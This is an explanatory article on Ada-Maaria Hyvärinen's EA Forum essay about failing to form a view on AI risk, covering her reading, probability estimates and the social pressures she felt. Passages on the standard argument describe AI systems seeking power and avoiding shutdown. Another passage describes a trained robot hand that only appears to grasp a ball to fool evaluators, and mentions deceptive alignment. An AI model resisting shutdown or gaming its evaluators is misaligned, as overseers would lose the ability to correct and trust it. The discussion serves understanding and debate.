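# Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen on failing to form a view on AI risk

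## Who Hyvärinen is and what her post responds to

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen is a Finnish data scientist and an organiser in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. On 17 April 2022 she published an essay, *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. AI safety is the field that works to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many people in EA treat this risk as one of the most important problems. Hyvärinen had studied machine learning and worked in it for years, and she had friends who took the risk seriously. She read the arguments but could neither accept them nor say where they went wrong.

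Her first degree was in mathematics. She then took a master's in computer science, choosing the Algorithms and Machine Learning track mainly for the algorithms. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data rather than following rules written by a programmer, seemed messy to her at first. She went on to specialize in natural language processing, which uses computers to work with human language. In 2018 she finished her thesis and became an AI developer at a large consulting company. By her count, she had five years of experience in the field when she wrote the post.

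She also came to EA in 2018, when a friend revived the dormant student group at the University of Helsinki. *EA Finland*, her early 2023 history of the Finnish movement, describes monthly discussions with around ten participants and almost no background reading. The group grew during the pandemic. In 2021 Hyvärinen organised the planning day where the volunteers decided to operate as a national organisation. In May 2022, a few weeks after the post, she became one of its four part-time employees, responsible for career advising.

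Most of her other writing on the forum is about the EA movement and its habits. *Unsurprising things about the EA movement that surprised me* appeared less than three weeks before the post on AI, and *Cultural EA considerations for Nordic folks* explains the British and American side of EA to Finnish and other Nordic readers. She has also published a short story, *The Fey Deal*. Hyvärinen lists "confused about AI safety" next to her profession on her forum profile.

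### The post

The post won the *Community Builder Writing Contest*, and the forum's page for the contest lists it as a forty-minute read. Hyvärinen opens with two scenes. In 2016 she plays a teenage hacker in a role-playing game and lets a superintelligent AI out of confinement, then learns that the game is based on a real thought experiment, which strikes her as fun and rather useless. In 2022, at a meeting of her local EA career club, she asks why anyone believes that people can build safe AI systems at all. A friend takes her to mean that AI will destroy humanity within decades and that nothing can be done. She doesn't think that, but she finds she can't explain what she does think, and she starts writing to find out.

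The post has four parts. Hyvärinen first describes her background in machine learning and in EA, and how she avoided the question for several years. She then gives her reactions to the books and the course, offers guesses about why she still has no coherent opinion, and ends with a short list of next steps. She advises readers looking for new arguments about AI safety to read something else. She hoped the post would help organisers who want to know how people react to the arguments, and others who were struggling to form an opinion. She also acknowledges that she had had little contact with people who work in AI safety, and that by "AI safety enthusiasts" she mostly means EA members who think the subject matters a great deal and may be considering a career in it.

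In the post, Hyvärinen describes failing to reach a view on AI risk. She does not try to refute the risk, and writes that being convinced AI could pose no risk at all would be "a stupid thing to be convinced about".

Hyvärinen wanted an inside view, a belief that a person holds because of arguments and evidence they have worked through themselves. The alternative is deference, which means adopting or moving towards a belief because other people hold it. Newcomers to AI safety felt some pressure to form an inside view. Neel Nanda described this in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, published in March 2022, six weeks before Hyvärinen's post. On his way into the field, he had heard that he needed to form an inside view rather than work on a problem because smarter people cared about it. He found this "incredibly stressful" and nearly gave up on the field. He eventually reached a position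 he was comfortable with, but Hyvärinen's account stops before that point.

### Four years of contact with the subject

Her dealings with AI risk before the post ran roughly as follows.

- 2018: Hyvärinen joins the Helsinki group. A philosophy student there, hearing that she works in AI, tells her that people in EA have "quite mixed feelings" about it. She spends an hour over lunch explaining to him how machine learning works.
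- 2019: Another philosophy student recommends Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the papers of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Hyvärinen looks up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote, and takes it for a list of ordinary good practice in machine learning. She borrows *Superintelligence* from the library and soon gives up on it.
- 2021: By now heavily involved in organising, she notices that other members are leaning on her doubts. One says he or she takes AI risk less seriously because Hyvärinen, who knows about AI, does not seem to think it important. She decides to read until she understands why so many people in EA are worried. She finishes *Superintelligence* and goes on to Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.
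- Winter 2022: She takes AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading course run from Cambridge, along with several other EA Finland volunteers. The course takes each of them five to seven hours a week.
- April 2022: She publishes the post.

*Superintelligence* (2014) gave her the classic philosophical case that an AI far more capable than any human could pursue goals nobody wanted, and explained why the obvious remedies do not work. *Human Compatible* (2019), by a computer scientist at Berkeley, tied the danger to existing technology such as recommendation engines and proposed building machines that learn what people value by observing them. AGISF gave her context for the scattered papers and blog posts her friends had been sending her, and a group of strangers to discuss them with.

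She much preferred Russell's book to Bostrom's. The designer of AGISF, replying under the post, was not surprised that reading had failed to convince her, and found neither book very persuasive. The designer thought that *Superintelligence* has too little about machine learning to support such large claims, and that *Human Compatible* spends only a couple of pages on the core of the problem. The designer had created the course mainly out of frustration at how badly people in the field had explained it to those who work in machine learning. Hyvärinen was close to the intended audience, but she finished the course still undecided.

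### The standard argument for AI risk

The books and the course give different versions of one argument. In outline it runs:

1. People may build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Capability does not bring good goals with it.
3. Most goals give a capable system a reason to seek power and to avoid shutdown.
4. Specifying what people want, precisely enough for such a system, is very hard.
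5. The result could therefore be a catastrophe that nobody is able to reverse.

The opening premise concerns two different kinds of system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A superintelligence is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. People have obvious motives for building AGI, and the worry is that superintelligence might follow. One commenter under Hyvärinen's post wrote that people will develop increasingly powerful AI to solve important problems and provide services that are in demand, and that more powerful systems will change more in the world, partly because that is what people want them for. Much of Hyvärinen's technical doubt concerned this premise.

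The claim that capability does not bring good goals with it is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it its usual form: more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, as opposed to an instrumental goal, which serves as a means to something else. Standard decision theory keeps the two sides apart in the same way. An agent choosing among actions computes, for each action *a*, an expected utility

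EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes the action, and U is how much it values that outcome. An agent can become far better at estimating P, and at finding clever actions to put into the formula, while U stays exactly as it was. If U counts paperclips, greater intelligence yields more paperclips. In the well-known thought experiment a superintelligent system with that goal turns the whole Earth into them, people included.

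It annoyed Hyvärinen that a popular online course from her own university repeated a common objection, that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also be clever enough to know its designers didn't mean for it to do that. The objection fails because a system may know what its designers meant and still act on the goal it has. Knowing their intentions changes P but doesn't change U. Hyvärinen saw no reason for a system to pick up human-like values "magically" while becoming good at something else. She wrote that she would once have half accepted the objection and could now explain why it fails, so her reading had helped her understand this part of the argument.

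A more serious objection is that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a walkthrough of the book's argument, stresses that for Bostrom a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals, which leaves open whether anybody is likely to make one like that. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, one that decision theory builds in from the start. It is true that the formula above is no evidence about real machines. But a link between intelligence and values would ease the worry only if it reliably led to values that are good for people, and showing that the separation is not absolute does not establish that. The argument for AI risk needs only a fairly modest claim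 from orthogonality, that good values do not come automatically with intelligence.

The argument depends more on instrumental convergence, which is meant to explain why a machine with an odd goal would come into conflict with people. Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve the final ones. Self-preservation is the standard example. A system can't make paperclips or cure diseases once it is switched off, so a system with either goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death. Money, computing power and influence over people are also useful for nearly any goal. Philosophers were still arguing about instrumental convergence years after Hyvärinen wrote.

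Their main complaint is that having a reason to do something doesn't mean you will do it. A novelist has a reason to want more money, since money buys time to write, but hardly any novelists rob banks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI rests on a strong version of the convergence claim, and that neither the leading informal defence nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about shutdown. It argues that getting from "self-preservation is useful for many goals" to a catastrophic difficulty in turning systems off requires substantial further premises, and that the empirical case needs much more evidence.

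Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He formalises it in decision theory and finds at least some truth in it, but doubts how much it predicts, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a newspaper or a harbour gives its owner more power depends on what the owner is trying to do. He finds that the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes might well be one. The objections therefore weaken the argument more for systems of middling ability than for the superintelligence it began with.

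That leaves the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The same commenter explained it to Hyvärinen without the field's jargon. Training an AI amounts to searching through possible programs for one whose outputs pass some test of being good. It is easy to check whether a program has labelled a picture of an animal correctly, and harder to check whether a proposed drug treats a disease. It is harder again to check whether a plan cuts carbon dioxide emissions "without causing anything that humans find morally wrong", because that test has to contain a good part of human morality. Even with a perfect test, developers can try a program on only a limited number of inputs, so they can miss bad outputs on the rest, just as checking an approximation to a wobbly curve at a few points can miss errors between them. The more powerful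 the system, the more damage a single bad output on an untested input could do.

Hyvärinen was easily persuaded that it is hard to make AI do what humans want. In her experience, it is hard to get even narrow models, built for a single task, to do what one wants. She would probably not board a spaceship steered by a machine learning system, because she had no idea how anyone could prove that the model was doing its job. Implementing "what humans want" seemed harder to her than steering a spaceship.

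Together, the premises support the conclusion that a catastrophe could happen. How likely it is depends on how much one believes each premise, and people can accept them all without being very alarmed. The commenter who carefully set out the argument gave about a 10% probability of existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, supposing that nothing else destroys humanity first, and remained sceptical that AI safety is the most important problem. Hyvärinen gave no estimate of her own and wrote that she did not know where such estimates came from and had found it very hard to find any.

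## Her technical doubts and how they compare with later AI

Hyvärinen estimated the risk in the comments under her post, not in the post itself. She put the chance that anyone builds AGI in the next hundred years at perhaps 1%. If AGI did arrive, she thought it would outdo people and probably destroy them.

The strongest version of her position is that AGI is very hard to build, that safe AGI must be harder, and that anyone who expects present methods to produce AGI should be able to explain where the training data would come from. On this view, people may meanwhile come to rely on powerful systems that fall well short of AGI and that nobody can verify, and those systems could do great damage too.

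### The two books

*Superintelligence* put her off largely because Bostrom seemed to her to believe that technology can do essentially anything. When she finished the book in 2021, she told a small EA group chat that some of it was so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". The technical passages lacked detail, and some used variables that Bostrom never defined. This was a poor start for someone whose job was to ask where the data comes from and how accurate a model has to be.

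One of Bostrom's ideas for giving a superintelligence acceptable values, the Hail Mary approach, is to have it approximate the values of superintelligences built by alien civilisations. Those values might be closer to human ones than the values of a random AI. Hyvärinen later worked out that these aliens live in other universes. As she read the proposal, Bostrom considered simulating all of physics to find out what their AIs value, and called this less ideal but "more easily implementable". She did not think this sounded very implementable. After passages like this, she found it hard to take even the more sensible parts of the book seriously.

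One commenter, who had accepted the book's arguments almost at once, agreed that the claim sounded ridiculous. But the commenter suspected that Bostrom had meant reasoning about hypothetical cases, not running a simulation, and thought the point mattered little either way. That seems right, because the Hail Mary approach is a proposed remedy, and a far-fetched remedy doesn't show that the problem is unreal. It does give a reader a reason to trust the author's technical judgment less, and Hyvärinen was reading the book partly to find out whether she could trust it.

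She thought Bostrom explained well why the first solutions that come to mind are hard to carry out. But she found one sentence on the website of MIRI, an alignment research institute, more convincing than his whole book. It raised the possibility that the future of civilisation could depend on people writing code that works correctly the first time they deploy it.

Russell's *Human Compatible* struck Hyvärinen as much more credible. The AGI he describes surpasses people without being godlike, because a group of human-level systems could exchange information far faster than a group of humans and could work together. He pointed out that people already spend much of their time at computers, so a strong AI on the internet could manipulate them fairly easily. He gave no enormous numbers, and his equations "were actually math". He also explained what existing systems lack and why deep learning,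 which trains neural networks with many layers, does not automatically lead to AGI. Hyvärinen already believed this, which may have made the book more convincing to her.

Russell convinced her that AI safety was not "random nonsense" and that people could do meaningful work on it. But it still seemed very far from being practically relevant with any method she knew, because AI would first have to make many leaps.

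### What she came to accept

By the time she wrote *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Hyvärinen agreed that alignment is hard and that good values do not appear as a by-product of intelligence. She had read very good replies to the usual claims that AI safety will be easy, and she found them easy to absorb because she is pessimistic about technology in general. She reasoned that safe AGI is a special case of AGI, so if AGI is hard to build, safe AGI should be even harder.

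Her question at the career club had shown that she was in one respect more pessimistic than the people trying to persuade her, who thought that safe AI was possible. One can assume that a safe system is possible in theory as long as nobody has proved that its properties contradict one another. But she noted that in machine learning, performance in practice is often worse than the theoretical best.

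A commenter concluded that the risk must then be high. Hyvärinen replied that she was not certain that safe AI was impossible. How much the difficulty of making AI safe mattered would depend on how much power people gave to AI systems and how much of the damage came from misuse. She thought that relying heavily on strong but unsafe systems could be an existential risk whether or not they used AI, so she found it easier to see the point of AI governance, which tries to influence how institutions develop and use the technology.

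### Deep learning, data and GPT-3

Hyvärinen was "fairly sure" that deep learning alone would not result in AGI, though she called this a gut feeling. One commenter asked how sure she was and listed techniques that researchers might combine: training on huge amounts of unlabelled data, adding a memory, generating new tasks automatically, training many variants side by side, and having systems play against themselves. She remained fairly sure and said her intuition, especially about language processing, was that joining different models and adding complexity did not improve quality or generality. She asked whether the commenter had found otherwise.

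Hyvärinen gave more of an argument for her doubt about data. A machine learning model, she wrote, cannot learn patterns that are not present in its training data. She distinguished this from the cruder claim that a model can only do things it has seen a direct example of, which is false even of narrow models. A translation program can handle a sentence that nobody has written before, because the patterns of both languages are in its data. But for many human abilities, she doubted that anyone had collected data that contains the relevant patterns.

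She applied this to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The commenter who had liked *Superintelligence* saw GPT-3 as strong support for the view that AI would one day be much smarter than people. Hyvärinen also found it fascinating, but mainly because it showed how many properties of language can be captured with statistics. She saw it as a fairly simple idea applied to a huge amount of data, not as a direct step toward an AI that automates science. Her intuition was that the available data lacks much of what it takes to do science well, though she admitted that she should think harder about what exactly was missing. One possibility is that published papers record what worked but omit most of the failed attempts and the judgment that led from one attempt to the next.

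Hyvärinen suspected that her job had shaped these intuitions. She estimated whether current technology could solve a given problem under given constraints, work in which it is better to err on the side of caution. She also had to explain to people that AI could not solve every problem. She acknowledged that asking what future systems might do calls for a different attitude, and she tried to be less conservative than came naturally to her.

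She also thought that current progress in AI was a bad basis for estimating the risk. If so, the weaknesses of the models she worked with are a bad basis too. She wanted a written account of the limits on AI systems that are not superintelligent. One reader strongly agreed, reasoning that a proof of what machine learning cannot do under certain constraints would narrow what people need to worry about.

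### The estimates

The numbers came out of a conversation with Otto Barten, a commenter who was convinced of AI risk and had just met her at an EA conference. He proposed splitting the risk from superintelligence into three steps and multiplying them:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(superintelligence | AGI) × P(destruction | superintelligence),

where the vertical bar means "given". Barten said that his own figures were not based on much.

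| Step | Hyvärinen | Barten |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI within 100 years | 1% | 50% |
| AGI leads to superintelligence | 99% | 70% |
| Superintelligence destroys humanity | 80% | 40% |
| Product | about 0.8% | 14% |

Hyvärinen's total is much lower than Barten's because she thought AGI was much less likely to arrive at all. She gave higher probabilities than he did for everything that happens after it arrives. If she had accepted his 50% for AGI and kept her other figures, her total would have been 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 40%, nearly three times his. If he had accepted her 1% for AGI, his total would have dropped to about 0.3%. Raising her AGI estimate alone to about 18% would have matched his total of 14%.

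The 40% may be too high because it may combine estimates for two different types of superintelligence. Her 99% was for a fairly modest superintelligence of the kind Russell describes, in which a team of AGIs outperforms a team of humans through, for example, more efficient communication. She gave a much lower probability to superintelligence as Bostrom describes it. She then gave 80% for the destruction of humanity, after remarking that this was hard to estimate without knowing the type of superintelligence. If she had Bostrom's type in mind, the 80% should be multiplied by that much lower probability instead of by 99%. But she and Barten differed by a factor of fifty on AGI, so that would remain their main disagreement even after a large correction.

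Hyvärinen's 0.8% estimate covers only the risk from AGI, not all the risk from AI. She did not enjoy putting numbers on her beliefs, and did it partly so that she could check later whether she had changed her mind. Before giving any figures, she told Barten that she was not convinced AGI was the most important part of the risk, because powerful systems without general intelligence could also be dangerous. She later added that somebody is more likely to build either advanced narrow AI or AGI than to build AGI, and counted this as a reason to take AI risk more seriously. How much this adds to the risk depends on whether a narrow system could cause a catastrophe on the same scale, which she did not work out.

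The weakest number in her chain is the 1%. She knew it was below the average estimate of AI researchers. When Barten asked whether she meant that AGI would never come or only that it would take longer than a century, she said AGI was not certainly impossible and would probably get easier with time. She was very pessimistic about "anything like current ML methods leading to AGI", but the 1% has to cover every method anyone might invent in a hundred years. Barten answered that nobody knows whether or when people will find the right algorithms, and that with thousands of people trying, 99% confidence in their failure was too much.

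Another commenter suggested that, as a last resort, people could eventually build an AGI by simulating a whole human brain, if general intelligence is a matter of computation and computers keep improving. One can doubt these premises, but to stay at 1%, a person has to be almost certain that this route and all the others will fail.

### The automatic doctor

Hyvärinen replied to Barten that algorithms were not the only obstacle. As a data scientist, she thought first of the available training data. Barten asked what data would still be missing after a hundred years, and she found her intuition harder to explain than she had expected. Her example was an automatic doctor that takes in all kinds of information about a patient and produces a diagnosis.

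Patients can easily provide some of the information by photographing themselves or taking their own temperature, but they may not be able to tell whether a joint is moving normally. A doctor judges that by hand, and nobody records what the hand feels. To collect the data, doctors might have to wear gloves that track the position of their hands during an examination, and somebody would have to store the readings together with the doctor's interpretation. An online shop collects purchase data simply by operating, but no ordinary activity produces data on healthy joints. Much of the data that people do collect is disorganised and unlabelled, and it can be hard to label afterwards.

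Barten asked how a human would learn the task. People first acquire general intelligence and can then pick up a specific skill from a few examples, without training separately for every job. An AGI might do the same, and it could also get what it needed by filming a healthy joint, looking for material online, or in the worst case sending a drone or a robot. He conceded that existing AI could not plan or understand a question well enough to do this, but given the money, people and time available, he thought the probability of developing such abilities should be at least some tens of per cent.

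His answer deals with the doctor but not with the underlying problem. A system that is already general can gather its own data, but its developers need data to make it general. Barten accepted this in his next reply and agreed that text alone might well not be enough. He had read that GPT-3 failed at instructions such as leaving every odd line of an answer empty. But models had kept improving as they grew, and it bothered him that nobody could completely rule out reaching AGI by making them larger.

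Hyvärinen came to agree with him that a generally intelligent agent could plan around a lack of data, and that a century is a long time to collect it. But her gut feeling was still that nobody could develop such intelligence from a single source such as text, however much of it there was. She noted that self-driving cars already combined several sources.

In a later reply she softened this doubt as well. She suggested that developers could perhaps train a model on text and then let it interact with people, so that it connected words to objects in the world. If its knowledge of language was rich enough, it might not need many such connections. She worried that she was thinking of the model too much as a person and said that her opinions kept changing, but she did not revise the 1% figure.

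Barten had also wondered whether the two sides differed mainly in imagination. Hyvärinen thought they might differ in whether they believed somebody would actually implement what people can imagine.

### What AI has done since

Her doubt about science has fared worst. According to *The case for AI safety* (feifan, 2026), an OpenAI model improved on Paul Erdős's 1946 approach to the unit distance problem in May 2026. The problem is how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős did somewhat better with a carefully scaled grid, and no human had beaten it in eighty years. Experts called the model's proof "elegant and clever", and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers described the result as a milestone in AI mathematics.

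The answer to an open problem is not in anybody's training data, but by Hyvärinen's own distinction, a model could still find it if the data contains the patterns of good mathematical reasoning. She doubted that the data contained enough of what doing science well requires. For mathematics at least, developers have found a way to get what is needed by building on large neural networks of the kind she had thought would not lead there directly. Proving a theorem that other people have posed is only part of science, which also involves choosing problems and running experiments, but she had no reason to expect that part from "statistics and programming" within five years.

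Her narrower claim, that text collected in advance is not enough for general intelligence, is harder to test because developers no longer rely on such text alone. They also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. The model therefore produces part of its own training data. This is similar to what Barten had suggested an AGI would do, except that the model doesn't have to be general first.

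Hyvärinen may therefore be right about collected text, but this would matter less than she supposed. Reinforcement learning with neural networks is still deep learning, so progress of this kind counts against her broader expectation, though it does not contradict the narrower one. It does little to make the automatic doctor possible, because a program can check a proof but can check whether a knee moves normally only if somebody has found a way to measure that.

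The evidence clearly favors raising the 1%, because an ability that she thought was largely missing from the data appeared early in the century she was forecasting. That ability is not AGI, and its appearance doesn't determine how much higher the estimate should be. But her total is very sensitive to this estimate, and at 18% she would be as worried as Barten.

Not every practitioner who shared her doubts has changed position. On 1 September 2022 a language technologist published a forum post that called Hyvärinen's post an excellent description of similar feelings. The technologist wrote that AI at work "hardly even works", while EA discussions treated AI as an incorporeal being independent of humans. The technologist was more sceptical than Hyvärinen, arguing that new models sometimes did incredible things but none was moving towards the agency and awareness that a superintelligence would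 require. To the technologist, the claim that AI is an existential risk also seemed impossible to falsify, since nobody can prove that something will not exist in the future.

When a reader later asked whether recent developments had changed these beliefs, the technologist said they were mostly the same. Progress had been incremental, and developers were using exponentially more computing power without a matching rise in capability, apart from a few exceptions such as coding. The technologist explained that a program can check work in mathematics and coding to some extent, so models can learn these skills without a body of human examples, but that most skills can't be checked this way. Creative writing, one of the technologist's research areas, had barely advanced and in some models had got worse, because no program can judge a story and developers had run out of human writing to train on.

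This is a good explanation of why AI advanced first in mathematics and code. It is less reassuring about the risk, because the exceptions are so large. A system that can write software and solve open research problems doesn't also need to write good fiction to be dangerous, and Hyvärinen had warned about powerful systems that are not general. The standard argument doesn't require awareness either, only a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. The point about computing power concerns how much progress costs, and would suggest a limit only if developers became unable or unwilling to pay.

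Hyvärinen's later remarks do not show whether she has revised her estimate. On the forum's page of her comments, *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies*, most of the entries after the exchange with Barten are about organising and EA culture. In one, she asks where to find the best current AI forecasts and estimates of doom, saying she has looked in various places and still has no idea. The line about being confused on her forum profile does not settle this either, since people often leave such lines unchanged for years.

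## Why reading and discussion did not settle her view

Hyvärinen's doubts about data and deep learning made her lean towards scepticism, but after two books and a course she still could not say what she thought. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* she blames this mostly on social and emotional causes, and she begins with the years when she did not really want to know.

### Avoiding the question

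As a student, she found talk of doomsday AI amusing. Her programs were statistics, and her professors, whom she respected, taught that the real dangers were biased data, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs. When a famous astronomer told a newspaper that AI had a "0–10%" chance of destroying humanity, she was annoyed mainly by how wide the range was.

In 2019, after giving up on *Superintelligence* for the first time, she began saying she didn't know enough to have an opinion. This was true, but more reading would have fixed it, and she was in no hurry. She later suspected that she had pleaded ignorance on purpose. As long as she knew little about AI risk, she could find most of EA sensible and this part strange without having to explain the difference.

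She values truthfulness, so the excuse did not last. She replaced it with the idea that she wasn't good enough to work on AI risk, whether or not it mattered. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made this easy to believe. It profiled exceptional people, and some of its advice aimed to get "10–20 people" in the whole world into a field. She reckoned that the site might be trying to change about 500 careers, and that hers was surely not one of them. A podcast episode then persuaded her that AI safety required a doctorate from a particular group at a particular top university, which left her a bit sad but relieved. A computer science student in her own group took the same passage to mean that a motivated person doesn't even need a doctorate.

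Whether a risk is real does not depend on who can reduce it, so this was no reason to leave the question alone. But a commenter who had studied psychology also recognised the block, and thought it had hindered their own attempts to form true beliefs about AI for quite a few months.

She also pointed to other dangers. In 2019 she told a meetup that she would worry about military drones and other misuse instead of "this futuristic superintelligence stuff". Nobody questioned this, and she did nothing about misuse. Later she saw that a danger from misuse doesn't rule out a danger from systems with the wrong goals, and she moved on to pandemics, which seemed to her a far more likely way for humanity to end. But she is not a biologist, and she was alarmed to notice that she found existential risks likely only where she had no expertise. She wondered whether virologists privately doubted the risk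 from pandemics, or whether everybody believes only in the risks they don't understand. She later rejected the second idea as clearly wrong, but it left her with a good reason to study AI risk, the one she already knew something about.

### Two meanings of "AI"

For a while, Hyvärinen could put off forming a view because she guessed that "AI" had come to mean two different things, which she called "AI (work)" and "AI (EA)". The AI she knew from work was neat but limited, while the AI in EA writing was powerful and dangerous. People who wrote about the dangerous kind seemed to care only about computing power, never about training data or algorithms. If the two kinds really were separate, her job taught her nothing about the dangerous one, and she could leave it to the people who seemed so confident about it.

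Then she saw an advertisement for a machine learning training camp for people interested in AI safety. The camp taught PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and sounded a lot like her daily work. If those skills were useful for AI safety, the two kinds of AI could not be entirely separate, so she gave up the strict version of her theory. The weaker claim that Bostrom's superintelligence has very little in common with a company's text classifier still seems right, and people who use one word for both will often misunderstand each other.

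She had also noticed that people around her, who were not much cleverer than she was, had formed opinions about AI safety firm enough to change their careers, so she started reading.

### What the reading left unclear

When she discussed the subject afterwards, she often could not tell what technical assumptions other people were making, and her usual questions about accuracy and data went unanswered. She could follow Bostrom's scenarios, in which everything is technically possible, and she could follow her own work. Much of the discussion fell between the two, and she had no idea how others knew which limits still applied there. One commenter thought this was the key to her difficulty and suggested that she was temperamentally uncomfortable with uncertainty, which she agreed was true.

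The vocabulary was an obstacle. People often explained a term differently from how Hyvärinen understood it, and when she asked them to clarify, some noticed that they weren't sure what it referred to. In a later forum comment, she raised a more basic problem with a post that recommended "Eliezer, Paul, Nate, and John", saying that new readers would need their full names.

She had a more serious objection to describing software in human terms. The AGISF curriculum described an agent learning to "deceive" the person evaluating it. For example, if someone judges from camera images whether a robot hand has picked up a ball, training rewards whatever looks like success, including a hand that hovers in front of the ball and only appears to hold it. Hyvärinen would call this a case of human evaluators "being bad at labeling images". The field also uses the term deceptive alignment for a system that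 misleads its developers on purpose, and using one word for both makes a labelling mistake sound deliberate. She was strict about this partly because she was tempted to think of software in human terms herself. She had empathy for her robot vacuum cleaner and her Python scripts, and she had to keep reminding herself that GPT-3 could not lie on purpose, since it did not know what was true.

Her friends often answered a question by sending a link. She would read the text and find that it did not address her confusion. When she told them so, some gave up and said it was fine for people to have different views, but she wanted to hear why they had found the text convincing. She guessed that some of them sent links to save time and others because they were afraid of saying something wrong. A commenter on her post linked to an article of his own, though he worried about being "another frustrating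 person sending you links". She read it, was mostly unmoved, and told him she didn't know what she was supposed to do next.

Hyvärinen wrote that it took her "way too long" to ask her friends what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always known AI risk was important and had started reading for that reason. The others had found the arguments convincing right away. The texts they sent her had mostly not changed their own minds, so it is not very surprising that the texts didn't change hers. The commenter who had accepted *Superintelligence* almost at once likewise said that their intuitions were doing "a lot of heavy lifting", and that learning more about AI safety had made them feel less able to give principled reasons.

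Hyvärinen tried to work out how her thinking differed from that of people who were convinced of AI risk, and ruled out most of the explanations she considered. She did not think she lacked feeling for abstract causes, because she found the idea of saving the world very motivating. Mathematical talent did not seem to explain the difference either, since she could name 15 people who had more of it than she did, and only one of them was interested in AI safety. It bothered her most that she could not model the beliefs of people who were convinced, so she did not know whether she disagreed with them.

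### The "AI safety compatible" manner

AGISF was supposed to help her form a view on AI risk, but it was hard on her. She caught herself sorting the readings into "trivially true" and "irrelevant, not how anything works". Over the weeks she talked more in the group meetings, and her friends in Finland began to respond more warmly to her views, but after each meeting she felt relieved, as if she had got away with something.

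She concluded that she had stopped taking part in discussions as herself and had slipped into a manner she calls "me but AI safety compatible". She switched quickly between topics, used the right slang, readily compared machine learning with human learning, relaxed her assumptions about what future systems could do, and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. She could plausibly have had all these traits, and she thought people in the field would like her better with them.

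Presenting a position instead of her doubts let her talk to people who might not have wanted to deal with her uncertainty all the time. But while she was doing this, she could hardly access her own intuitions. When she heard a good argument, she adjusted the position she was presenting, but her actual doubts stayed the same because she never brought them into the conversation. She jokingly compared this to inner misalignment, in which an AI system behaves as intended in training but has learned a different goal.

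A facilitator from the most recent run of the course, who also had professional experience in machine learning, replied that they had deliberately taught the material sceptically. The facilitator said that many of the arguments use ill-defined terms or are openly speculative, and that the field will fail if its founders' views shape everybody else's too much. The facilitator believed the group had responded honestly.

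Hyvärinen said that everyone she had talked to about AI safety was in favour of critical thinking, but that course discussions left little time for it. Five people discussing five texts in an hour and a half have about three minutes each per text. She thought a bigger problem was that participants can perform scepticism. They know that they are expected to think critically and then, probably, to reach much the same conclusions as everyone else, so they raise the objections a thoughtful person would raise. A facilitator who doesn't know them can't tell this from real confusion.

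Hyvärinen had seen something similar as a mathematics student. A professor found that students who had understood nothing asked no questions, because they felt they didn't understand enough to ask a good one, so he announced that "I did not understand anything" counted as a valid question. This helped somewhat, but she still often kept quiet.

The facilitator agreed that this was a terrible way for a discussion to fail, but pointed out that in undergraduate mathematics the professor is nearly always right, whereas nobody in AI safety has earned that much trust yet. This gives participants a good reason to speak up, but it does not help a facilitator find out whether they have. Asking for more scepticism may simply lead participants to perform more of it.

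### Reasons to want either answer

Hyvärinen accepted that motives were affecting her, but "not necessarily in the direction you think". People who suspect a machine learning specialist of motivated reasoning usually think she doesn't want her field to be dangerous.

She had a lot to gain from believing in AI risk. It would have given her an important and neglected cause, with funding, a welcoming community and people she admired already working on it. The field needed people with her training, and her specialty, language processing, was in fashion. But believing would also have meant concluding that nearly everyone who had taught her about AI or worked with her was wrong, and most of her friends outside EA would probably not have taken her seriously. Still, she thought she would be better off emotionally if she could press a button and be convinced "on a deep rational understanding level".

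She was more afraid of concluding that AI risk was not a priority. That would mean a movement that promised to use reason and evidence had made a very large mistake, and she would have to ask what else it had got wrong. With other members, she would have to either hide her opinion or risk losing their cooperation. She thought she might leave the movement altogether, which she did not want to do because she liked it and felt it helped her do good.

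She could not honestly believe in AI risk and was afraid to disbelieve, so remaining undecided was the least painful position. This plausibly explains why she reached no verdict, but it has no bearing on which verdict would be correct. Her doubts are less likely to have been merely convenient, since she remained unconvinced even though much of what she wanted pushed her towards belief.

She tested part of the fear by asking her EA friends whether they would still be her friends if she stopped investigating and treated AI safety as unimportant by default. Over a few hours of conversation, they said yes, at least unless she started actively working against AI safety, and added that plenty of people have fuzzy opinions. She decided that the demand for a coherent view had come from herself.

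### Whether better explanations would have helped

A simpler possibility is that people had explained the arguments badly. Richard Ngo, who designed AGISF, partly thought so, but his "default hypothesis" was also that she remained unconvinced in significant part because she applied unusual rigour. Another commenter found this plausible because the people they knew who had thought deeply about AI risk and come away unconvinced were often unusually rigorous too.

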